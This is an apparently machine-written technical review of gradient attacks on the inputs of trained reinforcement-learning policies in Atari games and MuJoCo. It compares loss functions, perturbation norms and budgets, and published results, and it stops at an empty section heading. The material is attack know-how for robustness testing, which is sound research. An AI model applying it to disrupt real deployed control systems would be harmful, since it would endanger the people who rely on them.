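# Gradient attacks on the inputs of Atari and continuous-control policies

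## Policies, observations and adversarial perturbations

Reinforcement learning trains a neural network to take a sequence of actions by rewarding good outcomes. The trained network, called a policy, receives a description of the present situation, such as the last few frames of a video game or the joint angles of a simulated robot, and outputs an action. Like an image classifier, a policy can be attacked through its input. An attacker who knows how the network responds to each number in its input can compute a slight change, often too small for a person to notice, that makes the policy act badly. Such changes, made at every time step, can ruin the performance of an agent that otherwise plays very well.

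Two groups reported the attack independently in early 2017. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, attacked agents for four Atari games. Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies*, attacked agents for only one of those games, Pong. Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024), in their survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, place a study by Behzadan and Munir slightly earlier. Huang and colleagues consider their work the first to mislead a trained agent at test time.

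### States, observations and returns

At each time step, the policy receives an observation x of the environment's state s and picks an action a. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward. In an Atari game, the state is the emulator's internal memory, which the policy does not receive; its observation is the picture on the screen. In MuJoCo, a physics simulator for jointed bodies, the observation is usually a list of positions and velocities that describes the body almost completely. Many papers therefore write s for both the state and the observation, but the attack changes only the observation.

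The return is the sum of the rewards over one episode, such as one game of Pong. Training algorithms usually maximise a discounted return, which multiplies a reward k steps ahead by γ^k. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps ahead counts for about 37 per cent of its original value. Attack tests normally report the undiscounted sum.

Attack designs often use two further quantities. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the expected future return of taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. The state value V(s) is the expected future return of following the policy from s, so it is the average of the Q-values weighted by the policy's action probabilities. A network that estimates either quantity is called a critic, and the policy network used with it is called the actor. An attack can do more damage in states where the Q-values of the actions differ more. In Pong, they are close together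 while the ball travels away from the paddle, because there is time to correct a wrong move, and far apart just before the ball arrives.

### How the main algorithms choose actions

The algorithm that trained a policy determines what an attacker can differentiate. Six algorithms account for nearly all of the victims in this literature.

*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) introduced the deep Q-network, or DQN, which has one output per available action, between 4 and 18 in the games used. Each output estimates that action's Q-value. The agent takes the action with the highest estimate, so the policy is deterministic apart from random exploratory moves. An attacker can differentiate the Q-values with respect to every pixel, but choosing the largest is a step function with zero gradient almost everywhere.

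*Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, 2016) introduced the asynchronous advantage actor-critic (A3C), which trains a stochastic policy. For Atari, the network ends in a softmax layer, which turns scores into probabilities, and the agent samples its action from them. A second output estimates V(s) and shares all the earlier layers, so an attacker with a copy of the network can compute gradients of both the policy and the value estimate.

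*Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) proposed TRPO, which also trains a stochastic policy. At each update, TRPO keeps the new action distribution close to the old one by limiting the KL divergence between them. The original algorithm estimates Q-values from the rewards along sampled episodes, so the attacker has a policy network to differentiate but no Q-network.

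PPO serves the same aim with a simpler rule, which removes the incentive to change an action's probability too much in one update. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) used a small network for MuJoCo tasks, with two hidden layers of 64 units. The network outputs the mean of a Gaussian distribution from which the agent draws its action. PPO learns V(s) rather than Q(s, a), which complicates attacks that require the value of a particular action.

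DDPG was developed for continuous actions, where DQN does not carry over because finding the action with the highest Q-value would take an optimisation at every step. Discretising the actions does not help much. Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues (2015) point out in *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning* that three settings for each of seven joints already give 2,187 combinations. DDPG trains a deterministic actor that maps the state to an action, and a critic that estimates the Q-value from the state and the action. Both are differentiable, so an attacker can follow the gradient from the critic's estimate back through the actor to the observation.

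*Soft Actor-Critic* (SAC, 2018) trains a stochastic policy to maximise the return plus the entropy of its action distribution, which keeps its behaviour varied. The policy and value networks are separate, and the attacker can differentiate either.

A tester can run any of the stochastic policies by sampling actions or by always taking the most probable one (the mean, for a Gaussian). The same perturbation can affect these two methods differently, so a reported result is hard to interpret without knowing which method the tester used.

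### What the policy receives

An Atari screen is 210 by 160 pixels in colour. For DQN, Mnih and colleagues converted it to grey, shrank it and cropped it to 84 by 84. They stacked the last four frames because a single frame does not show which way a ball is moving. The agent chooses an action only on every k-th frame and repeats it in between. Huang and colleagues used the same kind of stack for DQN, A3C and TRPO, and rescaled the grey values to between 0 and 1. The resulting observation has 84 × 84 × 4 = 28,224 numbers. On this scale, neighbouring grey levels of an 8-bit image are 1/255, or about 0.004, apart.

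This format is common but not universal. Kos and Song gave their A3C agent a single 42 by 42 frame, which has one sixteenth as many inputs as the common format. The budget ε is the largest perturbation that a test allows. Anyone comparing the budgets of two reported attacks has to check the frame size and the scale first.

MuJoCo observations are much shorter, with 17 entries for the two-legged Walker2d, 111 for the four-legged Ant and 376 for Humanoid. The entries have different physical units, so a change of 0.1 may be trivial for a velocity but large for an angle. Lillicrap and colleagues met the same problem in training and normalised each entry by its running mean and variance. Attack studies commonly do the same and measure the perturbation after normalisation. A budget of 0.05 then means 0.05 standard deviations in every entry, which is 0.1 radians per second for a joint velocity with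 a standard deviation of 2 radians per second. Converting such a budget into sensor error requires the normalisation statistics.

The input format depends on the task, not the algorithm. TRPO and PPO have trained both Atari players and simulated walkers, and Lillicrap and colleagues also trained DDPG agents from rendered images.

### Adversarial examples in image classifiers

The attack comes from work on image recognition. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) described inputs that a network misclassifies although they are indistinguishable from ordinary ones. In an example from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), an invisible perturbation makes a classifier label a panda as a gibbon. The perturbation changes each pixel by 0.007, about the smallest step in an 8-bit image after conversion to the network's input scale. Many other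 accounts reproduce this example, including *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019).

Their explanation uses a linear model that multiplies each of n inputs by a weight and sums the products. If an attacker shifts every input by ε, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative, the sum moves by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight. The change in the sum therefore grows with the number of inputs, even though no single input moves by more than ε. For the 28,224 inputs of an Atari stack, a shift of 0.001 moves the sum by about 28 times the average weight size. For the 17 inputs of Walker2d, the same shift moves it by only 0.017 times the average weight size, which is probably one reason why tests on MuJoCo vectors use far larger budgets. Random noise has no such effect, because its contributions mostly cancel.

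Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks, though not linear, are close enough to linear for the same reasoning to apply. They also showed that shallow models are vulnerable. A logistic regression that told handwritten threes from sevens with a 1.6 per cent error rate had a 99 per cent error rate under attack, although at the much larger perturbation budget of 0.25.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) needs only one gradient. Training a network involves computing how the loss, a measure of error, would change with each weight. FGSM holds the weights fixed and computes how the loss would change with each pixel. It then moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) notes that FGSM is designed for speed, not to find the smallest perturbation that works. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is slower because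 it takes several smaller steps, bringing the perturbation back within the allowed size after each one.

### One time step under attack

The attack applies this method to a victim policy, which is a trained policy whose weights are fixed. Most tests begin with a vanilla policy, trained without any defense against perturbations. For a Pong agent, one time step runs as follows.

1. The emulator is in its true state, with the ball and both paddles at definite positions.
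2. The game produces the observation, a stack of four grey frames.
3. The attacker feeds the stack into a copy of the victim's network, computes a loss that rises as the policy's choice gets worse, and propagates the gradient back to the input. The gradient has 28,224 entries, one for each pixel in the stack.
4. From the gradient the attacker builds a perturbation within the budget and adds it to the stack.
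5. The victim receives the perturbed stack and picks an action, perhaps moving the paddle down when the ball is going up.
6. The emulator carries out that action from the true state. The ball is where it always was, and the paddle has moved away from it.

The next frame is again a correct picture of the game, and the attacker computes a new perturbation for it. This is a per-step attack, which repeats this computation at every time step and does not plan ahead.

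Step 4 involves a choice between perturbing the whole stack and perturbing only the newest frame, which affects how realistic the attack is. Each frame stays in the stack for several time steps, so an attacker who perturbs the whole stack can show the victim the same frame several times, altered differently each time. Someone tampering with a camera could alter each frame only once, when it is the newest. Perturbing the whole stack gives the attacker more power, and it fits an attacker who can alter the data between the preprocessing and the network.

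Step 3 makes the white-box assumption that the attacker knows the victim's architecture and weights and can compute gradients through them. The attacker also needs a way to write to the input channel and time for at least one forward and one backward pass before each action, but does not need to control the game or know the reward. An attacker with full knowledge of the deployed policy may still lack the critic, because an actor-critic agent needs its critic only for training. Developers testing their own agents already satisfy the white-box assumption, since they have the weights.

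### The state-adversarial decision process

The usual formal model of a reinforcement learning task is the Markov decision process: a set of states S, a set of actions A, a reward function R, transition probabilities p and a discount factor γ. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, added one element to obtain the state-adversarial Markov decision process, or SA-MDP. The new element is a perturbation set B(s), which contains every state that the adversary may present in place of s. The adversary is a function ν that picks one of them. Each time step then obeys three rules:

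ν(s) ∈ B(s),  a ~ π(· | ν(s)),  s′ ~ p(· | s, a)

The policy draws its action from the perturbed state ν(s), but the environment transitions from the true state s. In the experiments, B(s) is the set of states that differ from s by at most ε in each coordinate. Because ν maps states to states, the model treats the policy's input as the state. For Atari, the state is therefore the stack of frames, not the emulator's memory.

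Zhang and colleagues assume that the adversary ν is deterministic, does not change over time and depends only on the current state. FGSM against frozen weights satisfies these assumptions. Kos and Song also tried an attack that computes a perturbation once and reuses it for the next nine frames, which violates the assumptions because the perturbation then depends on an earlier frame.

For a fixed policy, the values under the worst possible adversary satisfy an equation much like the ordinary one for state values:

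Ṽ(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a | ŝ) Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γṼ(s′)]

Because of the term Ṽ(s′), the worst adversary accounts for the whole future, including its own later perturbations. A per-step gradient attack has no access to p or Ṽ and uses a simpler loss instead. The expected return under such an attack is therefore an upper bound on the worst-case expected return, because a better adversary with the same budget may reduce it further.

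A toy example shows how far an adversary can reduce the return. There are three states and two actions, and in each state one action earns a reward of 1 and the other earns nothing. The rewarded action is the second one in state 1 and the first one in states 2 and 3. With γ = 0.99 and no adversary, the best policy has a value of 100 from every state. Suppose an adversary can present any state as any other, and shows state 2 when the true state is 1, and state 1 when the true state is 2 or 3. The policy then picks the wrong action every time and its value falls to 0. A policy that picks at random has a value of 50 with or without the adversary, because it ignores the state it is shown. Zhang and colleagues use the same example to prove that the best policy against an adversary may have to be random, and that there may be no policy that is best from every starting state. The perturbation set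 here is much less restrictive than a small ball around the true state.

They also prove that the loss of value is at most a constant α times the largest change that any allowed perturbation makes to the action distribution, measured by total variation distance, which runs from 0 to 1. For γ = 0.99, α is about 19,800 times the largest reward, while no state can be worth more than 100 times the largest reward. If rewards are never negative, the bound is therefore informative only when the distance is less than about 0.005. The bound is a good reason to train policies whose action distributions change little under perturbation, but it seldom guarantees a minimum return.

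### Why a policy is not just another classifier

Unlike a classifier's test data, the frames of a game have no correct labels. Both 2017 studies instead used the victim's preferred action on the clean observation as the label and pushed the policy away from it. This assumes that the victim plays well. If it doesn't, pushing it away from that action may do no harm, or may even help.

Misclassifying one image has no effect on the next, but a policy's mistake can affect the rest of the episode. Schott and colleagues point out that a perturbed observation has this effect only if it changes the action. A changed action alters the true state from then on and may lead the policy into situations that were rare in training. A walker that falls loses all the reward it would have earned by walking on, and in a game the harm from an action may appear only thousands of time steps later. Unlike an image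 classifier, a policy can also recover from a mistake through its later actions.

The share of actions that an attack changes is a poor measure of harm. Kos and Song found that Pong's six actions have only three distinct effects: up, down and nothing. An attack that switches the policy from one "up" action to the other counts as a success by the standard used for classifiers, but it doesn't change the game. Harm should be measured by the return, which is noisy. Huang and colleagues averaged it over ten episodes for each result, and Zhang and colleagues averaged it over fifty.

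The same obstacle limits proofs of robustness. For a classifier, one can prove that no perturbation within the budget changes the label of a given image, and count such images to get a guaranteed error rate on a test set. For a policy, an action certificate proves that no perturbation within the budget changes the action chosen in a given state. Zhang and colleagues obtained one for every frame of their Pong episodes with a specially trained DQN, which also guarantees the return of those episodes. They consider a certified return impossible for most tasks, because the dynamics and rewards are too complex to trace once even a few actions might change.

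## Choosing a loss function for policies with discrete actions

FGSM and PGD can raise any loss that has a gradient, and the choice of loss determines which wrong action the attack tries to cause. Game frames have no correct labels, so the attacker has to build the loss from what the victim's network computes, such as action probabilities, Q-values or a state value.

A DQN agent in a state with three available actions, A, B and C, might give them Q-values of 2.0, 1.9 and −3.0, and so pick A. If the estimates are right and the agent plays undisturbed afterwards, switching to B lowers its expected discounted return by 0.1 and switching to C lowers it by 5.0. The common losses differ mainly in which of these switches they make more likely. In the formulas, x is the true observation, x̂ is the perturbed one, and a* is the action the victim ranks highest given x.

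### Pushing the policy away from its preferred action

Huang and colleagues used the cross-entropy between the policy's output and a distribution that puts all its weight on a*:

J(x̂) = −log π(a* | x̂)

The attacker raises J, which lowers the probability of the preferred action. For A3C and TRPO the formula applies directly, because those networks output probabilities. A DQN's choice of the highest Q-value has no useful gradient, so Huang and colleagues passed the Q-values through a softmax:

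π(a | x̂) = exp(Q(x̂, a) / T) / Σ_b exp(Q(x̂, b) / T)

They set the temperature, T, to 1. Only the attacker's calculation uses the softmax, and the victim still takes the action with the highest Q-value.

In the example, the softmax gives A a probability of 0.523, B 0.473 and C 0.004. With T = 1, the gradient of the loss is

∇J = π(B) ∇[Q(B) − Q(A)] + π(C) ∇[Q(C) − Q(A)]

B has 134 times the weight of C, so the attack works almost entirely to raise B above A. Even a very small perturbation may close the gap of 0.1 between them, but switching to B makes the victim's choice only 0.1 worse. A larger budget does not redirect the attack toward C, because the loss keeps rising as B moves further ahead of A. This loss is least effective when the second-best action is harmless to the victim, as with Pong's duplicate "up" actions.

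### Pushing the policy towards the worst action

Pattanaik, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks*, objected that lowering the probability of the best action need not raise the probability of the worst one. Their loss names a target, the action a_w with the lowest Q-value on the true observation:

J_w(x̂) = −log π(a_w | x̂)

The attacker minimises the loss −log π(a_w), where a_w is the worst action. Pattanaik and colleagues present a theorem that this objective gives the optimal attack, but they define an attack as a perturbation that makes the worst action more probable. Their proof shows that minimising the loss maximises π(a_w), but not that it reduces the return as much as possible.

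In the example, the worst-action attack targets C and has to close a gap of 5.0. Suppose a perturbation of size ε can change the difference between any two Q-values by at most 1,000 × ε. B can then overtake A at a budget just above 0.0001, while C needs just over 0.005, 50 times as much. At a budget of 0.001, the cross-entropy attack switches the victim to B, and the victim loses 0.1. The worst-action attack narrows C's deficit from 5.0 to 4.0 and may well leave the choice of A unchanged. At a budget slightly above 0.005, the victim can lose 5.0 under the worst-action attack but probably still loses 0.1 under the cross-entropy attack.

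A worst-action attack that only partly succeeds is useless against a DQN. Raising the softmax probability of the worst action, C, from 0.004 to 0.3 doesn't change the DQN's choice while another action stays on top. The same increase would do a lot of damage to a policy that samples its actions.

The loss also requires accurate Q-values. Pattanaik and colleagues assume that the agent has trained long enough for its estimates to be close to optimal, and note that nobody has proved this for deep networks in general. The estimates are probably least reliable for bad actions, which a trained agent seldom tries. A3C, TRPO and PPO have no Q-network, so the attacker would first have to train one.

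### Tests on Cart-pole and Mountain Car

Pattanaik and colleagues compared four attacks on two small control tasks. In Cart-pole the agent pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole, and in Mountain Car it rocks an underpowered car out of a valley. They attacked agents trained with Double DQN, a variant of DQN that overestimates Q-values less. An observation is a vector of four numbers in Cart-pole and two in Mountain Car. The researchers scaled these numbers to lie between 0 and 1 and limited the Euclidean length of the perturbation.

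Their gradient-based attack works as follows at each time step.

1. It computes the gradient of the worst-action loss once, at the true observation, and scales it to length 1.
2. It draws a number of random step lengths and moves the observation by each of them along that direction.
3. For each candidate, it finds the action that the victim would choose.
4. It looks up the Q-value of that action in the true state, and keeps the candidate with the lowest one.

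The second attack, naive sampling, replaces the gradient direction with random noise and keeps the same value check. The third, which they call stochastic gradient descent (SGD), takes as many gradient steps as the first two take samples and uses the final point without checking its value. The fourth is the FGSM attack of Huang and colleagues. The first attack (gradient-based) lowered the return most, and naive sampling lowered it more than SGD or FGSM did.

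The worst-action loss cannot explain all of this ranking. Cart-pole has only two actions, so the worst action is also the only alternative to the preferred one. The two losses therefore have gradients in the same direction, and the gradient-based attack's lead over FGSM on that task must come from something else, such as the sampled step lengths, the value check or the different norm. Naive sampling also suggests that the loss is not the full explanation, since it beat two gradient methods without using a gradient. A value check takes little computation and works with any loss, provided that the attacker has Q-values. Random directions cover the neighbourhood of a point well in two or four dimensions, but not in the 28,224 dimensions of an Atari stack.

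The same experiments included an older kind of agent, which estimates Q-values with radial basis functions. Each function is a smooth bump centred on a fixed point of the input space, and the Q-value is a weighted sum of the bumps. These agents were more robust than the deep networks on both tasks. Pattanaik and colleagues suggest that this is because ReLU networks, which are piecewise linear, produce a more "jerky" function than the bumps do. The settings fit this explanation. The Cart-pole bumps had a variance of 2/9, or a standard deviation of about 0.47 on inputs that range from 0 to 1, so a small shift of the input barely changes any of them. Such a coarse model can represent Q-values for four inputs but would not scale to images.

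### Saturation, temperature and the margin loss

Suppose a developer multiplies every reward by 100, so the Q-values in the example become 200, 190 and −300. The agent behaves as before and is just as easy to fool, but the cross-entropy attack changes. At a temperature of 1, the softmax gives A a probability of 0.99995 and B a probability of 0.000045. The probability of C is about 10⁻²¹⁷, which 32-bit arithmetic stores as zero. The softmax has saturated, meaning that its output hardly responds to its input.

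The gradient of the loss is now about a hundredth of its former size, even though the Q-values change 100 times as fast with each pixel. FGSM uses only the signs of the gradient, so it still works here, but it fails when the victim's preference is clearer. If B had originally trailed A by 1.1, the gap would now be 110 and the probability of B would also be stored as zero. The computed gradient would then be exactly zero, so FGSM would return the observation unchanged. For gaps between about 17 and 100, the probability of A rounds to 1 while that of B is still above zero. The computed gradient then raises B's Q-value without lowering A's, which is a worse direction than the true gradient's.

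A tester could easily mistake this failure for robustness. DQN training for Atari usually clips each reward to between −1 and 1, which keeps true Q-values below 100 when γ = 0.99. Agents trained on raw scores may have far larger Q-values.

The worst-action loss does not saturate at the start in this way. Its target begins with a probability near zero, where −log π(a_w) is steep, so the gradient is at full strength. But the code must compute the logarithm of the softmax in one operation, because otherwise the probability can round to zero before the logarithm is taken.

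Raising the temperature prevents saturation. With T = 100, the scaled Q-values give the same probabilities as the original ones did with T = 1. But if the temperature is too high, much of the perturbation goes into raising actions that a small budget cannot bring to the top. For the original Q-values, T = 10 gives B a weight of 0.381 and C, which is out of reach, a weight of 0.234. A sensible temperature is therefore close to the typical gap between the two highest Q-values, which a tester can measure in a few episodes without an attack.

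The margin loss removes the softmax and with it the temperature:

M(x̂) = max over a ≠ a* of Q(x̂, a) − Q(x̂, a*)

In the example, M = Q(B) − Q(A) is −0.1, or −10 after scaling. Scaling multiplies the gradient of M by 100 but doesn't change its direction, so FGSM computes the same perturbation. The loss is also easy to interpret, because the victim changes its action exactly when M becomes positive. For policies that output probabilities, the attacker can use the softmax inputs in place of Q-values.

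Zhang and colleagues used this margin to train DQN agents that keep their top action under perturbation. Their training penalty replaces any margin below −c with −c, where c is a small positive constant, so that training stops widening margins that are already safe. An attacker who copies the penalty with this limit gets a zero gradient in every state where the Q-value of the victim's top action exceeds all others by more than c. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by searching for the perturbation using the margin without the limit, then applying the limit afterwards.

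The margin solves the scaling problem but still pushes the policy toward the closest competing action, which in the example is the harmless B. An attacker can instead choose a target action t and raise Q(x̂, t) minus the highest other Q-value. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) uses a margin of this kind against deterministic victims and trains a second network to pick the target at each step. Without such a network, a tester can target each action in turn and keep the perturbation that causes the action with the lowest Q-value in the true state. Atari games have at most 18 actions, so this takes at most 17 attacks per time step. In the example, it finds the harmful switch to C if the perturbation budget allows it, and otherwise the switch to B.

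### Distances between action distributions

Another group of losses measures how far the whole action distribution has moved and does not single out any action. Zhang and colleagues introduced the maximal action difference (MAD) attack for continuous actions, and later studies applied the same idea to discrete ones. It maximises the KL divergence:

D_KL(π(· | x) ‖ π(· | x̂)) = Σ_a π(a | x) log [π(a | x) / π(a | x̂)]

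Apart from a constant, this is also a cross-entropy, but with the victim's full original distribution instead of the single label a*. The two losses are nearly the same when that distribution puts almost all its probability on one action, and they differ when it spreads the probability over several.

In the example, a perturbation that lowers the Q-value of A from 2.0 to 1.0 makes the victim switch to B, and the KL divergence at a temperature of 1 is 0.122. A perturbation that raises the Q-value of A to 3.0 strengthens the victim's preference for A, and the divergence is 0.118. The loss is therefore almost the same for an attack as for a perturbation that protects the victim. Huang's cross-entropy distinguishes the two, rising from 0.65 to 1.25 in the first case and falling to 0.29 in the second. The KL divergence is also at its minimum of zero on the true observation, so an attacker has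 to start from a random point nearby, and that point may determine the direction of the search.

Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Adversarial Attacks in Reinforcement Learning from Policy Distribution Perspective*, proposed an attack called DAPGD, which maximises the Bhattacharyya distance. For discrete actions it is

D_B = −log Σ_a √(π(a | x) π(a | x̂))

The sum measures how much the two distributions overlap, from 0 if they have no action in common to 1 if they are identical. Duan and colleagues argue that a loss built on one sampled action captures only a local weakness of the policy, because the agent can choose a neighbouring action that works almost as well. A distance between distributions also takes these neighbouring actions into account.

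This argument supports distances in general, but there is less reason to prefer the Bhattacharyya distance to the KL divergence. For small changes, the Bhattacharyya distance is about a quarter of the KL divergence, so both have nearly the same gradient direction. In the example, it is 0.030 when A falls to 1.0 and 0.028 when A rises to 3.0, so it has the same weakness. The two losses can differ more under larger perturbations.

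Duan and colleagues say that DAPGD suits discrete and continuous actions, but they tested it only on three driving tasks with continuous actions, against agents trained with TRPO. In a task that rewards reaching a goal, DAPGD reduced the return from 26.0 to 20.0, while TPGD, an existing attack based on the KL divergence, reduced it to 20.3. The gap was wider in a task about reaching buttons, where DAPGD reduced the return from 9.1 to 5.4 and TPGD reduced it to 6.5. In a separate comparison on the button task, the Bhattacharyya distance also did better than the KL divergence, the Jensen–Shannon divergence and the Wasserstein distance at every number of steps. The projection step is worth checking before implementing the attack, because the published listing adds the clipped perturbation to the already perturbed observation, where a projection would add it to the true one.

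### Lowering the state value

Actor-critic agents estimate V(x), so an attacker can look for the perturbed observation x̂ with the lowest V(x̂). Zhang and colleagues point out that this loss is flawed because V(x̂) estimates the return the victim would get if x̂ were the true state. The attacker needs to know the return the victim will get when it chooses its action from x̂ but takes it in the true state x.

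A loss that lowers the victim's estimate of a state's value may not change its action. If a perturbation lowers every action's Q-value by 10, the estimated value of the state falls by 10 and the victim still picks the same action. In Pong, an observation in which the ball looks harder to reach has a lower value, but the right response may still be to move up. The loss can change the action indirectly, particularly in networks such as A3C's, where the value and the policy share their earlier layers and disturbing one is likely to affect the other.

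The indirect route can be effective. *CIVA* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) attacks DreamerV3, an agent that learns a model of its environment and acts on an internal summary of past frames, by lowering the critic's value estimate. The attack restricts the perturbation to 32 directions common in similar attacks from an earlier run, and smooths it from frame to frame. On Pong, with a large budget of 24/255 per pixel, it reduced the return from 21 to 3, while MAD reduced it to 7 and DAPGD to 19. Each figure is the average of five episodes.

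These numbers do not show which loss is better. On a walking task, Wang and colleagues also ran the value loss without the 32 directions and the smoothing, and the return fell by 13 per cent, compared with 26 per cent for the full method. On Pong, the value attack changed the action distribution by an average KL divergence of 0.184, while MAD, which is designed to maximise that divergence, changed it by 0.155. The two attacks led the agent through different states, so the averages are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that MAD's search stopped well short of the maximum.

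### Comparisons on Atari games

Two studies from 2021 compared several of these losses on the same victims. They gave them different names:

| Loss | Sun and colleagues | Qiaoben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, away from the preferred action | MinBest | Deterministic MAD |
| Towards the action with the lowest Q-value | MinQ | Critic |
| KL divergence | MaxDiff | Stochastic MAD |

Sun and colleagues used very small budgets. In Pong, no pixel could change by more than 0.0002, a twentieth of one grey level. Their average returns for DQN agents were:

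| Game | Budget | No attack | Away from preferred action | Towards worst action | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 0.001 | 96 | 53 | 88 | 95 |
| Pong | 0.0002 | 21 | −10 | 14 | 15 |
| RoadRunner | 0.0005 | 46,278 | 17,012 | 5,765 | 36,074 |
| Freeway | 0.0003 | 34 | 12 | 15 | 22 |
| Seaquest | 0.0005 | 10,650 | 3,820 | 6,468 | 5,718 |
| Alien | 0.00075 | 1,623 | 819 | 938 | 869 |
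| Tutankham | 0.00075 | 227 | 30 | 88 | 130 |

Huang and colleagues' cross-entropy loss did more damage than the worst-action loss in six of the seven games, and more than the KL divergence in all seven. This is consistent with the example, since a small budget can close a narrow gap between Q-values but not a wide one. In RoadRunner, the exception, the attack could apparently often make the agent choose the worst action, though the results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 12,331 around the mean of 5,765. Sun and colleagues also attacked agents trained with A2C, a synchronous version of A3C. Cross-entropy beat the KL divergence in five of six games, and the worst-action loss did not apply because A2C has no Q-network.

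None of the three losses came close to the worst case. With the same budgets, the attack that used a trained network to pick targets reduced the DQN agents' returns to −21 in Pong and to 0 in RoadRunner and Tutankham.

Qiaoben, Ying and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, allowed much larger perturbations and found smaller differences. Against DQN in Pong, all three losses brought the return to between −18 and −21. In BeamRider, where the agent scored 2,252 without an attack, single-step attacks reduced its score to 134 with the worst-action loss, 189 with cross-entropy and 451 with the KL divergence. In Space Invaders, cross-entropy did slightly better than the worst-action loss. Each result is an average over only five episodes, so most of these gaps are weak evidence of a real difference between the losses. The perturbation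 budgets were also large enough for random noise to cut the DQN agents' returns by more than half in Space Invaders and BeamRider. With budgets that large, almost any gradient attack succeeds, so the test cannot distinguish the losses well.

Qiaoben and colleagues also explain why both untargeted and worst-action losses can fail to cause the worst outcome. In their grid-world example, the route to a reward and the route to a penalty pass through the same square, and both continue with a step to the right. An attack that always pushes the agent away from its preferred action prevents that step, which keeps the agent from reaching the penalty. The worst-action loss can fail because the victim's Q-values are estimated as if it will play well after the mistake, when the attack actually continues. In Pong, a single wrong move while the ball is far away does almost no harm, but twenty in a row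 may put the ball out of reach. This is probably another reason why cross-entropy does so well there, although each switch it causes seems to do little harm.

Their own attack first trains a "deceptive" policy π⁻ to earn as little as possible in the game. At each time step it then makes the victim imitate that policy by minimising D_KL(π(· | x̂) ‖ π⁻(· | x)). With ten PGD steps, this reduced the DQN agents' returns to 0 in Space Invaders and 7 in BeamRider, compared with 80 and 134 for the best of the other losses. Against PPO in Space Invaders it had almost no advantage, with a return of 166 compared with 172 for the KL divergence. To train π⁻, the attacker needs access to the game and its rewards, and about a million steps. Each perturbation depends only on the current observation, but the target policy has been trained to take later rewards into account.

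For a test without such training, the evidence favours the margin or cross-entropy loss at small budgets, with a check on the temperature if the victim is a DQN. The worst-action loss is a useful second attack where Q-values are available, since it clearly did best in RoadRunner. KL divergence is a weak choice as the only loss for discrete actions, although it did best in one of the A2C games, Seaquest, where the return was 46 under KL divergence and 356 under cross-entropy.

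Published results do not always make clear which loss the attack used. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats MAD as inapplicable to discrete actions and reports "PGD" for a PPO agent in Pong, while other papers use MAD on Atari under one of the names in the table above. The software library *RoAd-RL* (2026) offers FGSM, PGD and a method that changes only the few most influential inputs, and describes all three as maximising a general "policy loss". Because these names specify only how the attack searches, anyone comparing two such results has to find the loss, and for a DQN the temperature, in the code.

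## Choosing the norm, size and number of steps for a perturbation of Atari frames

The attacker uses the loss to choose a direction in which to move the observation, and the budget ε limits how far it can move. The norm defines how that distance is measured, so the same ε can permit a faint change to every pixel under one norm and a new object on the screen under another.

### One gradient step under three norms

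Let d be the number of inputs in the observation x, η the perturbation, and g the gradient of the loss J at x. For a small perturbation the loss is close to linear:

J(x + η) ≈ J(x) + Σᵢ gᵢηᵢ

The attacker chooses η to make this sum as large as the budget allows. The ℓ∞ norm of η is the largest absolute change to any single input, the ℓ2 norm is its Euclidean length, and the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes.

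Huang and colleagues derived the best perturbation for a linear loss under each norm, and matched the budgets so that they could compare the results. A perturbation that changes each of the d inputs by exactly ε has an ℓ∞ norm of ε, an ℓ2 norm of ε√d and an ℓ1 norm of εd, so they used these values as the three budgets.

- **ℓ∞, budget ε.** Each input can move by ε regardless of the others, so each should move in the direction of its own gradient: η = ε sign(g). This is FGSM, and the loss rises by ε‖g‖₁.
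- **ℓ2, budget ε√d.** For a fixed length, the sum is largest when η points along the gradient: η = ε√d g / ‖g‖₂. The loss rises by ε√d‖g‖₂.
- **ℓ1, budget εd.** A unit of change costs the same at every input, so the attacker should put all of it where the gradient is largest. The loss rises by εd‖g‖∞.

A stack of four Atari frames has d = 84 × 84 × 4 = 28,224 inputs, so √d is 168. A budget of ε = 0.001 therefore allows a change of up to 0.001 to every input under the ℓ∞ norm, a perturbation of length up to ε√d = 0.168 under the ℓ2 norm, or a total change of up to εd ≈ 28 under the ℓ1 norm.

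The three gains always fall in the same order:

ε‖g‖₁ ≤ ε√d‖g‖₂ ≤ εd‖g‖∞

The gains under the three norms are equal only if all the gradient entries have the same magnitude. If the entries followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the gains at ε = 0.001 would be about 22.5 for ℓ∞, 28 for ℓ2 and 120 for ℓ1. A real gradient may well be more concentrated, for example around a ball or a paddle, which would widen the gaps.

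Huang and colleagues found that the ℓ1 attack lowered returns most at equal ε. The way the budgets are matched favours this result, because every perturbation within the ℓ∞ budget is also within the ℓ2 budget, and every perturbation within the ℓ2 budget is also within the ℓ1 budget. An ideal attacker can therefore never do worse with ℓ1 than with the other norms, whatever the shape of the loss, so the finding is weak evidence that policies are especially sensitive to sparse changes.

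### Pixel limits and the fake ball

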